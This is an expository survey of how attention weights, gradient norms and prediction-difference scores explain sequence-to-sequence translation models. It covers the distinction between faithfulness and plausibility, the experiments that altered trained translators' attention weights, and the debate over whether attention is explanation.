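# Attention weights, gradient norms and prediction difference as explanations of sequence-to-sequence models

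## How a translation model picks each word, and what an explanation of that word claims

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that turns one sequence of words into another. Researchers first built these models for machine translation, where a model reads a German sentence, for example, and produces an English translation one word at a time. Summarisation and speech recognition systems have since used the same design. Even a small model has tens of millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from them why a particular English word appeared. Explanation methods address the narrower question of which of the words available to the model that output word depended on.

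The methods fall into three main families, based on attention weights, gradients and the change in probability when a word is removed. They often produce different explanations for the same word, and the studies that compare them also reach different conclusions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, ranked prediction difference, a removal method, first out of four methods and attention third. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, found attention among the best of eight methods, at least on the smaller of their two translation systems, but the eight did not include prediction difference.

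### One sentence, five predictions

A translation model works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of rare ones. The list of tokens a model can read or write is its vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German, and the smallest German-English systems that Li and colleagues tested had 8,876 possible output tokens. Papers in this field usually use "word" to mean any token, whole word or fragment. Every token has an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that the model learns in training and uses in place of the token.

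The encoder takes the embeddings of the source sentence and computes one vector for each position in it. The decoder writes the translation. At each step it combines the encoder's vectors with the words already written (the prefix) and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In symbols, with $x$ for the source sentence, $y$ for the translation, $y_t$ for its $t$-th word and $y_{<t}$ for the prefix before that word:

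$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

This is the chain rule of probability, so it is exact. The source sentence and the prefix together form the context $c_t$ of the $t$-th prediction.

A model might translate *Sie hat den Brief geschrieben* as "She has written the letter". When it picks the first word, the prefix is empty. *Sie* at the start of a sentence can mean "she", "they" or the polite "you", but the singular verb *hat* leaves only "she", because the other two readings would need *haben*. The choice of "She" therefore depends on both *Sie* and *hat*, though a dictionary would pair it only with *Sie*. The third word, "written", corresponds to *geschrieben* at the end of the German sentence, but its form depends on the English prefix, since "She" without "has" would be followed by "wrote". The choice of "letter" depends mostly on *Brief*.

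The German sentence stays the same through all five predictions while the prefix grows, so each prediction has a different context and needs its own explanation. The grammar is only a guide to what a trained network does, so testing is needed to find out whether a particular model depends on *hat* when it outputs "She".

### Recurrent models and Transformers

The comparisons in this field use two designs. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced the older one, which later papers call RNN-Search. A recurrent network processes a sentence one position at a time, updating a running state at each step. The RNN-Search encoder runs one such network forwards and another backwards and joins their results, so the vector for each source word carries information about the whole sentence, but mostly about the neighbouring words.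 Before each output word, the decoder takes a weighted average of these vectors, using weights called attention weights.

The Transformer of Vaswani and colleagues uses self-attention instead of a running state. In its encoder, every position repeatedly takes in information from every other position. Its decoder does the same over the prefix, with a mask that blocks later positions, and then draws on the encoder's vectors through cross-attention, which corresponds to the weighted average in the older model.

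RNN-Search has attention weights only for source words. The prefix affects the next prediction through the running state, with no weight for any individual prefix word, which is why Li and colleagues could not score attention on that model. A Transformer has weights for both source and prefix words. The original model has six decoder layers with eight parallel attention units ("heads") in each, so every output word comes with 48 sets of cross-attention weights. Anyone using attention as an explanation has to select or average these sets to get one number per source word.

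In both designs, the encoder's vector at the position of *Sie* may already contain the information that the verb is singular, so a weight on that position may apply to a mixture of information about the pronoun and the verb. Bahdanau and colleagues describe a similar dependence between neighbouring words in English-French translation, where "the man" becomes "l'homme" and the choice between *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'* depends on the noun. In their example, the weights for *l'* covered both "the" and "man".

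### Whose prefix?

Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each word in a human translation, given the source sentence and a prefix. In teacher forcing, this prefix comes from the human translation rather than the model's own predictions. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with free decoding, in which the model is used without a reference translation and its own earlier predictions become its input. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) explains that, because of this mismatch, one early mistake puts the model in a context unlike any from training, where further mistakes become more likely.

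Suppose the human translation of the example is "She wrote the letter", but after "She" the model gives its highest probability to "has". Under teacher forcing the next prefix is still "She wrote", so every later prediction, and every explanation of it, is based on a context the model would not have reached by itself. Researchers also have to decide which output word to explain. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues took the prefix from the human translation but explained the word that the model ranked first. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed one set of explanations for the human translation and another for their model's own translation.

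The two standard measures of a model's quality line up with these two modes. Perplexity goes with teacher forcing. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th right word, then over $N$ words

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 8,876 words would give a perplexity of 8,876. The "right word" can come from a model instead of a human, as in the test that Li and colleagues designed, where it is the word another model would have chosen.

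BLEU can score only a finished translation. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it computes the share of runs in the output that also occur in a human reference. A repeated run counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference that contains it most often. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the output is too short, and papers usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100. Against the reference "She wrote the letter", the output "She has written the letter" matches on three of five single words, one of four pairs, and nothing longer, even though it is a good translation. BLEU gives no direct credit for synonyms or paraphrase, as *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) notes. Researchers compute it over whole test sets, where runs with no match matter less.

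BLEU scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one English-Finnish system's output at 22.04 with one reference translation and 25.25 with two. Differences in how the reference was split into tokens changed scores by as much as 1.8 points, which is more than the improvement many papers report. A gain in BLEU is therefore much more meaningful when the baseline comes from the same study.

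### The relevance score

Li and colleagues write every explanation method as a function $\phi(w; y, c_t)$ that takes a context word $w$, the output word $y$ being explained and the context $c_t$, and returns a numerical relevance score for $w$. If $\phi$ is larger for *geschrieben* than for *den* when $y$ is "written", the method ranks *geschrieben* as more useful for that prediction. Their test uses only this ranking, which helps because the raw scores from different methods have different units and some can be negative.

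The families define $\phi$ differently. Attention weights record where the decoder drew its information from. Gradients measure how sensitive the output word's probability is to a very small change in a context word's embedding. Prediction difference measures how far that probability falls when the context word is removed.

An attribution map collects the scores for a sentence in a table, usually with source words as rows and output words as columns, and papers print it as a heat map. The map for the example has 25 cells. The prefix adds ten more scores, from none for "She" to four for "letter", but many published maps leave them out. *Inseq* (2023), which presents a software toolkit for computing such maps, recommends including the prefix in most cases. Whether the model ends a sentence, for instance, can depend on what it has just written. Source scores alone are still useful for identifying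 which source word each output word translates.

Scaling can also mislead. Nourbakhsh and colleagues stretch each column to run from 0 to 1, so the top source word for "written" gets a 1 even if the source sentence hardly affected the model's choice of that word.

Some of these methods, including gradients, came to translation from classification, where the problem is simpler. A program that labels film reviews as positive or negative chooses once between two options, and its input is fixed. A translation model chooses among thousands of words, so asking "why *written*?" leaves open whether the alternative was "wrote", "sent" or "they". It also makes a new choice at every position in the output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, point out that one must therefore decide which parts of the output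 to explain as well as how, and that a reasonable explanation gets longer as the sentence does. Their method divides the explanation into groups of related input and output words. The model's input also changes at each step, because it includes the prefix, the words produced so far. The prefix affects how much each source word matters, and it can almost determine the next word by itself, as when a fixed phrase needs its last word.

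### Looking right and being right

A heat map with a bright cell where *geschrieben* meets "written" is satisfying to readers because they know enough German to expect the match. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that papers had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness, which Li and colleagues call fidelity, is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's prediction.

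Jacovi and Goldberg show how much the two can differ by imagining a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlight content words, and their decisions would improve, even though no map would contain any information about which words the model had used.

Translation provides less artificial examples. German marks most professions for gender and English mostly does not, so a translator has to look elsewhere in the sentence, often to a pronoun. Suppose a system translates every "nurse" as the feminine *Krankenschwester*. When it translates "The nurse said that she was tired", the heat map for that word highlights "she", the clue a human translator would use. But changing "she" to "he" would leave *Krankenschwester* unchanged, so the heat map is wrong about the model.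 The example is realistic, since *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019) tested four commercial and two academic systems and found significant gender bias in all of them, in every language tested.

Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Pronouns*, looked for this pattern in two models, Flan-T5 and mT0, using sentences in which a pronoun always fixes the gender of one profession. In English-German, mT0 chose the right form for 92% of men but only 22% of women in stereotypically male jobs. A model that reliably used the pronoun would show no such gap. They also used a gradient-based score to measure how much the pronoun contributed to the translated profession. For Flan-T5 in German, the score averaged 0.149 for men in stereotypically male jobs and 0.221 for men in stereotypically female ones, at similar accuracy (80% and 77%). This suggests that the model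 often reaches the correct masculine form with less help from the pronoun than one would expect, given that the pronoun fixes the gender. mT0's accuracy gap is stronger evidence, because the gradient-based score is itself one of the methods whose faithfulness is in doubt.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also exclude human-made answer keys, because an explanation should account for the model's errors too, and a key records what the model should have done. By this standard, the popular translation test of comparing explanations with human word alignments measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

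Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that a heat map assumes some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The example sentence does not fit the second assumption well, because *hat* matters for "She" only when the ambiguous *Sie* is present, and two separate numbers cannot show that dependence. They do not think this makes heat maps worthless. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. A score could then be good enough on a recurrent model and poor on a Transformer.

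## Attention weights: what they record and whether the prediction depends on them

Attention weights are the easiest of these scores to get, because a translation model computes them every time it predicts a word. Anyone who can run the model can plot them as a heat map. Bahdanau and colleagues did so in the paper that introduced the attention mechanism, and read the maps as showing which source positions mattered more for each output word. This reading assumes that a position with a large weight had a large influence on the word. There are several reasons to doubt this assumption in the model's arithmetic, and experiments that alter the weights suggest that it holds much better for some words than for others.

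### From scores to weights

Write $h_j$ for the encoder's vector at source position $j$, and $s$ for the vector that describes the decoder's state just before the next output word. In a Transformer, each attention head multiplies $s$ by a learned matrix to get a query $q$. It multiplies every $h_j$ by two other learned matrices to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score for that position, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

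$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The head then computes the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, and the decoder uses the result to update its state. In RNN-Search, which is simpler, a small neural network computes the scores from the decoder's state and each $h_j$, and the weighted sum uses the $h_j$ directly.

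Suppose that when the model is about to output "written", the scores for *Sie hat den Brief geschrieben* are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 3. Their exponentials are 1, 2.7, 1, 2.7 and 20.1, which add up to 27.5. So *geschrieben* gets a weight of 0.73, *hat* and *Brief* get 0.10 each, and *Sie* and *den* get 0.04 each. These weights depend only on the query and the keys. The vector the decoder receives also depends on the values, which a heat map of the weights doesn't show.

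Softmax also limits what the weights can show. They are never negative, so they cannot mark a source word as making the output word less likely. They always sum to one, so the source sentence gets the same total weight whether the output word depended entirely on the source or was already determined by the prefix.

### Forty-eight sets of weights and one heat map

Researchers have used different methods to reduce a Transformer's many sets of cross-attention weights to one. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, averaged the weights from the last layer's heads, following the software they used. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, tried the second-to-last layer and an average over all layers, among other options.

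The choice matters because heads can give most of their weight to different words. If one head gives *geschrieben* a weight of 0.9 and another gives *hat* 0.9, a map of either head alone has one bright cell, but on a different word. Averaging the two heads gives each word a little under half the weight. This average is a fair summary only if the decoder uses both heads equally, and the weights don't show whether it does.

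Chen and colleagues linked each output word to the source word with the largest attention weight and compared these links with human word alignments. They used the alignment error rate (AER), on which 0 is perfect agreement and 100 is none. For English-German translation, the second-to-last layer scored 36.5 and the average over all layers scored 50.8. Scores this far apart mean that the two maps often give the largest weight to different source words, but they do not show which map is more faithful, because AER measures plausibility.

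Choosing the layer or head whose attention map agrees best with human alignments makes the explanations look better without making them more faithful. Chen and colleagues avoided human labels by training a second model to translate in the opposite direction and choosing the pair of layers, one from each model, whose links agreed best. This method still favours layers that match words with their dictionary translations. A layer that drew on *hat* to choose "She" would score badly, though a developer might want to find exactly that link.

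### Rival words get the same explanation

The decoder computes its attention weights before it computes a probability for any output word. The weights therefore cannot depend on the output word $y$, as a relevance score $\phi(w; y, c_t)$ can in the notation of Li and colleagues. At any one step, they give the same explanation for every word in the vocabulary.

Ding and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw in treating attention as word alignment. Suppose that after "She" a model gives similar probabilities to "has" and "wrote". "Has" corresponds to *hat* and "wrote" mostly to *geschrieben*, so the explanation should change with the word. But the attention weights stay the same whichever word the model outputs or the researcher asks about.

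The weights can still be relevant to the word the model ranks first if the decoder's state already contains enough information about that word. Chen and colleagues measured this information by training a small network to recover words from the state at each layer of a German-English model. The network recovered the latest word of the prefix more than 98% of the time at every layer. It recovered the next word at most 83.5% of the time, and much less often in the lower layers. The query comes from this state, so in the lower layers the weights mostly concern the latest word of the prefix.

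*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from its German-English model. When the decoder has produced "a" and is about to produce "student", its early layers put their attention weight on *ein* and its later layers on *Schüler*. Averaging the weights over layers would mix evidence about "student" with a match for "a", which is already in the prefix.

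Chen and colleagues used this by reading the weights one step late, when the word of interest has become the newest word of the prefix. With that shift, the third layer of their German-English model reached an AER of 20.9, compared with 33.3 for the second-to-last layer without it. The sixth layer had an AER of 81.5 with the shift. The shift helps identify which source word an output word translates, but it cannot explain why the model chose the output word, because the decoder computes the later weights after that choice and they can affect only the words that follow.

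### Large weights on small vectors

A head's output is a sum of vectors, and a vector's contribution depends on its length as well as its weight. Kobayashi and colleagues rewrite the computation to make this visible. After the weighted sum, each head multiplies the result by a further matrix $W^O$. Because multiplication by a matrix is linear, one can apply it to each position separately before adding:

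$$\sum_j \alpha_j f(h_j), \qquad f(h) = (hW^V + b^V)W^O$$

Here $W^V$ and $b^V$ are the learned matrix and offset that produce the value vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues propose using the length of each term, $\lVert \alpha_j f(h_j) \rVert$, in place of the weight $\alpha_j$. A position with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5 then scores 0.3, while a position with a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 2 scores 0.6, which reverses their order. For a layer with several heads, numbered $m$, they add the heads' vectors for a position before measuring the length, $\lVert \sum_m \alpha_j^{(m)} f^{(m)}(h_j) \rVert$. This also deals with the averaging problem within a layer, since a head that adds only short vectors has little effect on that length.

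Kobayashi and colleagues first applied the correction to BERT, a Transformer encoder that learns by filling in missing words. Earlier studies had found very large attention weights on BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that larger weights on this token tended to come with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the token contributed little. For ordinary words, weight and vector length were almost unrelated (−0.06). Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were no smaller, so a plain attention map of BERT overstates the contribution of words like "the".

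In their German-English translation model, the end-of-sentence token had large attention weights but small vectors, like BERT's separator token. The correction brought the attention maps somewhat closer to human alignments, lowering the best layer's alignment error rate (AER) from 29.8 to 25.0 when they read the weights one step late.

The correction leaves other problems in place. It does not depend on the output word, so competing words still get the same explanation. It measures the length of a vector and ignores its direction, so two positions with long vectors both score highly even if the vectors cancel out, and a long vector counts even if it has no bearing on the word in question. Choosing a head also remains unreliable. Kobayashi and colleagues trained their model five times from different random starting points and each time picked the head with the largest average contribution.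 That head's AER was between 23.6 and 25.7 in four runs and 77.5 in the fifth.

### What a position stands for

A weight on one source position applies to a vector that already combines information from several words. Researchers call this "context mixing".

Mixing between positions in the encoder can distort an attention map. As a simplified example, suppose the vector at *Sie* gets 60% of its information from *Sie* and 40% from *hat*, while the vector at *hat* gets 90% from *hat* and 10% from *Sie*. If the decoder gives the two positions weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the pronoun appears four times as important as the verb in the attention map. But the pronoun's share is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the two words contributed equally. A real encoder mixes information non-linearly, so there are no fixed percentages that could be used to correct the map.

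The clearest evidence that mixing matters comes from text classification. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with gradients in two kinds of model. One used a recurrent encoder that read the text in both directions, and the other processed each word separately, with no mixing, before attention combined the results. The measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On sentences from film reviews, attention and gradients correlated at about 0.4 in the recurrent model and 0.69 in the model without mixing. On one set of simple reading questions, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.84.

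Part of this gap arises because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they took the gradients. With the weights fixed, a word in the model without mixing can affect the prediction only through its own position, so its gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. But they found a similar gap, averaging about 0.375, when they deleted each word and recomputed everything, including the attention weights.

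*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes further support from work by Mohankumar and colleagues. They noticed that the vectors at different positions of recurrent classifiers were very similar, and trained models to keep these vectors more distinct. Erasing the positions with high attention then changed the models' decisions more easily.

Mixing can also make attention look worse than it is. When a model puts weight on a source word that doesn't translate to the output word, it may be using that word as context. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) explains that attention differs from word alignment because some of the weight goes to context words that influence the translation of the current word. If a model puts weight on *hat* when it outputs "She", a comparison with human alignments counts that as an error,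 although the weight may be a good description of what the model used.

### Weight on the end of the sentence

In Transformers, much of the attention weight often falls on the last source token. Ding and colleagues credit this observation to a 2018 study by Tang and colleagues. It may happen because the softmax function makes every head distribute a total weight of one, even when the source contains nothing useful for it at that step, and weight on a token with a very short vector has little effect on the result. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT's separator token works this way, and Kobayashi and colleagues found short vectors there, which is consistent with the idea. In translation, such weight may also indicate that the model relied on the words it had already written, since Nourbakhsh and colleagues note that attention partly reflects how a model balances the source against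 those words.

Many heat maps leave out the end-of-sentence token, which can make a small weight look like strong evidence. Suppose the token has a weight of 0.90, *geschrieben* has 0.06 and the other words share 0.04. If a researcher drops the token and rescales the rest to add up to one, *geschrieben* ends up with 0.60. Using the lengths of the vectors partly avoids this, because a small contribution stays small unless someone rescales it.

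### Changing the weights in a trained translator

These arguments show how attention weights could mislead, but not how often they do. A more direct test is to change the weights in a trained model and see whether the output word changes. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, ran this test on a German-English model trained on the IWSLT 2014 dataset. The model had two layers of LSTM units, a common type of recurrent network, and only one set of attention weights, so there was no need to choose between attention heads.

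For each of the 139,465 tokens in the model's translations of the test sentences, Moradi and colleagues changed the attention weights at that step only, kept the prefix the same, and checked whether the model still produced the same word. They reasoned that if the weights justify a word, contradictory weights should produce a different one.

Three of their changes create contradictory weights: shuffling the weights at random while making sure the top position changes, giving every position the same weight, and removing the highest weight and using softmax to distribute the weight over the remaining positions. Other changes were meant to show how the decoder uses attention. The table gives the share of words that stayed the same, separately for function words (such as "the" and "of", along with punctuation and the end-of-sentence token) and content words.

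| Change to the weights at one step | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with a new top position | 33% | 6% |
| Made uniform | 53% | 11% |
| Highest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| Kept under at least one of the three changes above | 68% | 21% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Only the last encoder vector used | 20% | 2% |
| Only the top position used | 71% | 83% |
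| Top weight kept, the rest made equal | 86% | 86% |

In one example from Moradi and colleagues, the model translates *verfügbar* as "accessible" with most of its attention weight on *verfügbar*. When they took all the weight off that word and gave the most to *alle* ("everyone"), the model still produced "accessible". Function words made up 68% of the output, so the rates of 68% for function words and 21% for other words mean that the model still produced a little over half of all tokens under at least one contradictory set of weights. The true share must be at least as high, since they tried only three kinds of change and a wider search could find more.

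The model still predicted the end-of-sentence token in 94% of cases. Moradi and colleagues link this to earlier research that found hidden units in translation models that track length, and advise against using attention to explain why a model ended a translation too soon.

They conclude that attention weights cannot reliably explain a model's decisions, but their figures for content words are fairly encouraging. Removing the highest weight changed 85% of content words, and using the top position alone preserved 83%. So for most content words, the position that a heat map highlights was both needed for the prediction and nearly enough for it. The words probably didn't change only because the altered weights were unlike those in training, since putting all the weight on one position is also unusual and left most words unchanged.

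Some of the content words that survived were probably easy to guess from the prefix. "Bit" (88%) and "course" (87%) were among the most robust, and they often complete "a bit" and "of course". The 21% therefore likely understates how well attention does on content words that can be predicted only from the source sentence.

Attention weights are less reliable as explanations for function words. Removing the highest weight left 52% of these words unchanged, so a bright cell above "of" or "the" is weak evidence that the model needed that source position. When Moradi and colleagues set all the weights to zero, only 9% stayed the same, all of them commas. With uniform weights, which give the decoder an average of the source, 53% stayed the same. Many function words therefore seem to need some information from the source, not just the prefix, but no particular position in it. The 9% may be too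 low, however, because a decoder trained with attention never receives an all-zero vector from it, and may fail for that reason alone.

The test also records only whether the top-ranked word changes. If a word's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.40 but it still ranks first, it counts as unchanged, although the weights clearly mattered. A word can also stay first because the source contains two clues, each sufficient to predict it. The model may have used the clue with the high weight even though it could have predicted the word without it.

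### Training a model to depend on its attention

In a follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021) turned the test into a score, the share of output words that change under all three contradictory sets of weights. An ordinary German-English model scored 76% on content words and 32% on function words, close to the earlier results. Among the parts of speech, numerals scored highest, at 84%, and particles lowest, at 13%. The high score for numerals makes sense, because it is seldom possible to predict which number comes next from the preceding English words.

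They then trained models to score higher by adding a penalty to the usual training objective. If $\hat{y}_t$ is the word the model picks with its own weights and $\alpha^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th set of altered weights, training minimises

$$-\log P(y_t \mid c_t) + \sum_k \lambda_k \log P(\hat{y}_t \mid c_t, \alpha^{(k)})$$

The first term rewards correct translation. The second lowers the probability of the model's own choice when the attention weights are wrong. The constants $\lambda_k$ set how much each kind of change counts. Training with this penalty from the start went badly, so the model was first trained normally and the penalty was added afterwards.

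The German-English scores rose to 89% for content words and 86% for function words. BLEU also rose, from 24.85 to 25.21 in the German-English model and from 19.68 to 20.4 in a Czech-English model. Moradi and colleagues suggest that the penalty stops the decoder from relying too heavily on the prefix. They also trained models to concentrate their attention on fewer words. This roughly halved the spread of the weights but did not improve the scores, so the sharpness of a heat map does not indicate that it is faithful.

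The trained models are less certain evidence about faithfulness, because their training used the same three changes as the test. Some of the improvement did carry over to a change not used in training, since a model trained only against shuffled weights changed 97% of its function words under uniform weights, compared with 48% for the ordinary model. But a network could also score well by producing a different word whenever its weights are abnormal, without relying more on the source word that normally receives the most weight. Keeping only the top position, as in the 2019 study, would help distinguish these two explanations, because a model that relies on that position should still produce the same word.

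### The dispute over classifiers

Moradi and colleagues took their method from a debate about text classification. Jain and Wallace had argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. They found that neither was consistently true for recurrent classifiers. Correlations between attention weights and gradients were mostly below 0.5, and gradients agreed more closely with the effect of deleting words than attention weights did with either measure.

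For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They often found some. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered weights highlighted "was", with practically the same prediction. Detecting diabetes in hospital notes was an exception. When the model had predicted that a patient was diabetic, changing the weights usually did change the output, probably because the evidence was concentrated in a few words.

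Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Bastings and Filippova report that Serrano and Smith modified attention weights and found that the vectors with high weights were often not the ones that mattered most to the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their altered weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and fitted new ones to each text separately, so they never showed that any single model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a second explanation does not make the first one false. When the input is a long review and the output is a single number, many weightings unsurprisingly lead to the same number.

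Their experiments partly supported each side. When they made the attention weights uniform and retrained the models, accuracy on two news-topic tasks hardly fell, and they set those tasks aside because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the remaining tasks, they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, although these weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had.

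They then gave both sets of weights to a simple classifier that sees each word on its own. For film reviews, the classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the imitators' weights. So the original weights contained information about which words mattered for the task. This doesn't show that they describe how the original model made a given prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that the imitators should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful account. In a later study, which Bastings and Filippova also describe, Pruthi and colleagues trained models to give little weight to chosen words while still relying on them.

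### How much carries over to translation

Neither side tested translation, where predictions depend more on attention. Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 study by Vashishth and colleagues, which found that uniform weights make a translation model much worse, while random weights hardly affect text classifiers. In the experiment by Moradi and colleagues, only a small share of content words stayed the same under uniform weights, which also suggests that translation depends on attention. The objection that attention was unnecessary to begin with therefore does not apply to translation, but the objection to detached weights still does, because Moradi and colleagues also imposed their weights from outside, one word at a time.

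It may be harder to train a model to match another model's predictions using different attention weights when the task involves relating two texts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method worked for classification but failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method might also fail for translation, which relates two texts too, but one method's failure is modest evidence that such models are harder to train.

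Some problems with using attention weights as explanations are worse in translation than in classification. In a classifier with two labels, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so sharing the same weights does little harm. In translation, candidate words also share the same weights, but they can depend on different parts of the source. A translation model can also use the prefix to predict the same word after its attention has changed.

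Most of the experiments that altered weights used recurrent models with a single attention mechanism. Moradi and colleagues left Transformers to future work because attention heads might differ in faithfulness. They expected attention to become less faithful in larger models, whose decoders are better at predicting the next word from the prefix, but they did not test this.

Bastings and Filippova think much of the dispute misses the point. In their view, its participants mostly want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and want this for developers, who need faithfulness more than plausibility. Methods based on gradients or on removing words address that question directly. They start from the output the researcher wants explained and usually cover the whole computation, back to the input embeddings, whereas attention weights describe one point along the way. Convenience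 is not a strong reason to prefer attention either, since a gradient takes about one line of code and one extra backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova still consider attention worth studying for its role inside the model. They base their argument on what each method computes, without new experiments, and acknowledge that some of the alternatives have also proved unreliable.

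## Gradient norms and gradient times input

A gradient measures how quickly the probability of the output word would change if a context word's embedding changed slightly. A word is a discrete item and has no slope, but the numbers in its embedding can vary continuously. If $e_w$ is the embedding of context word $w$, the gradient is

$$g(w, y) = \frac{\partial P(y \mid c_t)}{\partial e_w}$$

The gradient is a vector because the embedding is one. The smaller models of Li and colleagues used embeddings with 256 entries, so each gradient has 256 entries too. Each entry is the rate at which the probability rises as one number in the embedding increases and the rest stay fixed. Together they give an estimate for any small change $\delta$ to the embedding:

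$$P(y \mid c_t \text{ with } e_w + \delta) \approx P(y \mid c_t) + g(w, y) \cdot \delta$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the network as a linear function in the neighbourhood of the actual sentence.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, gives $g$ for every source and prefix word in one backward pass, but each pass explains only one output word. Training uses only the sum of the gradients over a sentence, but Li and colleagues point out that an explanation needs the gradients for each output word separately, so a 25-word translation takes 25 backward passes.

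Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, brought this method to language from computer vision, where researchers had used it to find the pixels responsible for an image label. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who compared four methods in 2020.) One of their models was a sequence-to-sequence autoencoder, which reads an English sentence and tries to reproduce it. When it was about to write "hate", the gradients were largest around "hate" in the input. Later in the sentence, the gradients were larger for the prefix. For the output word "boring", "plot" and "is" in the prefix had larger gradients than "boring" in the input.

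The words "the plot is" do not determine which adjective comes next, so a model that copies "boring" correctly must have got it from the source. A large gradient on "is" shows only that changing "is" would disturb the prediction. Li, Chen and colleagues may therefore have been too quick to conclude that the influence of the source fades as the prefix grows.

### From a vector to one number

A heat map needs one number per word. Researchers use three main ways to get it:

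$$\lVert g \rVert_1 = \sum_i |g_i|, \qquad \lVert g \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}, \qquad g \cdot e_w = \sum_i g_i\, e_{w,i}$$

The first two scores are the L1 norm of the gradient, used by Li and colleagues, and the L2 norm, used by Nourbakhsh and colleagues. Some papers average the absolute values instead, which ranks words the same way as the L1 norm. The third score is gradient times input. Bastings and Filippova say that a gradient norm measures "sensitivity" and gradient times input measures "saliency", but many other papers call the norm saliency.

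The three scores can disagree even when embeddings have only two entries:

| | Gradient | Embedding | L1 norm | L2 norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | (0.3, −0.3) | (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Word B | (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Word A ranks first by the L1 norm and second by the other two scores. The L2 norm is the slope of the probability in the steepest direction, which is the most the probability can change per unit of a small step. The L1 norm is the corresponding maximum when every entry may move by the same small amount, so it favours gradients spread over many entries.

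A norm is never negative, so it cannot separate evidence for a word from evidence against it. In a German-English model, Ding and colleagues found that the word *nur* ("only") had a high norm for the output word "should" but a strongly negative gradient times input, meaning that *nur* had made "should" less likely. They accept that a norm is good enough for error analysis, where influence in either direction matters.

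Gradient times input is a linear estimate of how much the probability would fall if the word's embedding were replaced with zeros. Setting $\delta = -e_w$ in the Taylor expansion gives an estimated fall of $g \cdot e_w$, so the score is positive when the estimated probability falls and negative when it rises. Ding and colleagues derived the same formula by analogy with images. They represented each source word as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that word's place in the vocabulary, and took the derivative with respect to the 1, as if it were the brightness of a pixel.

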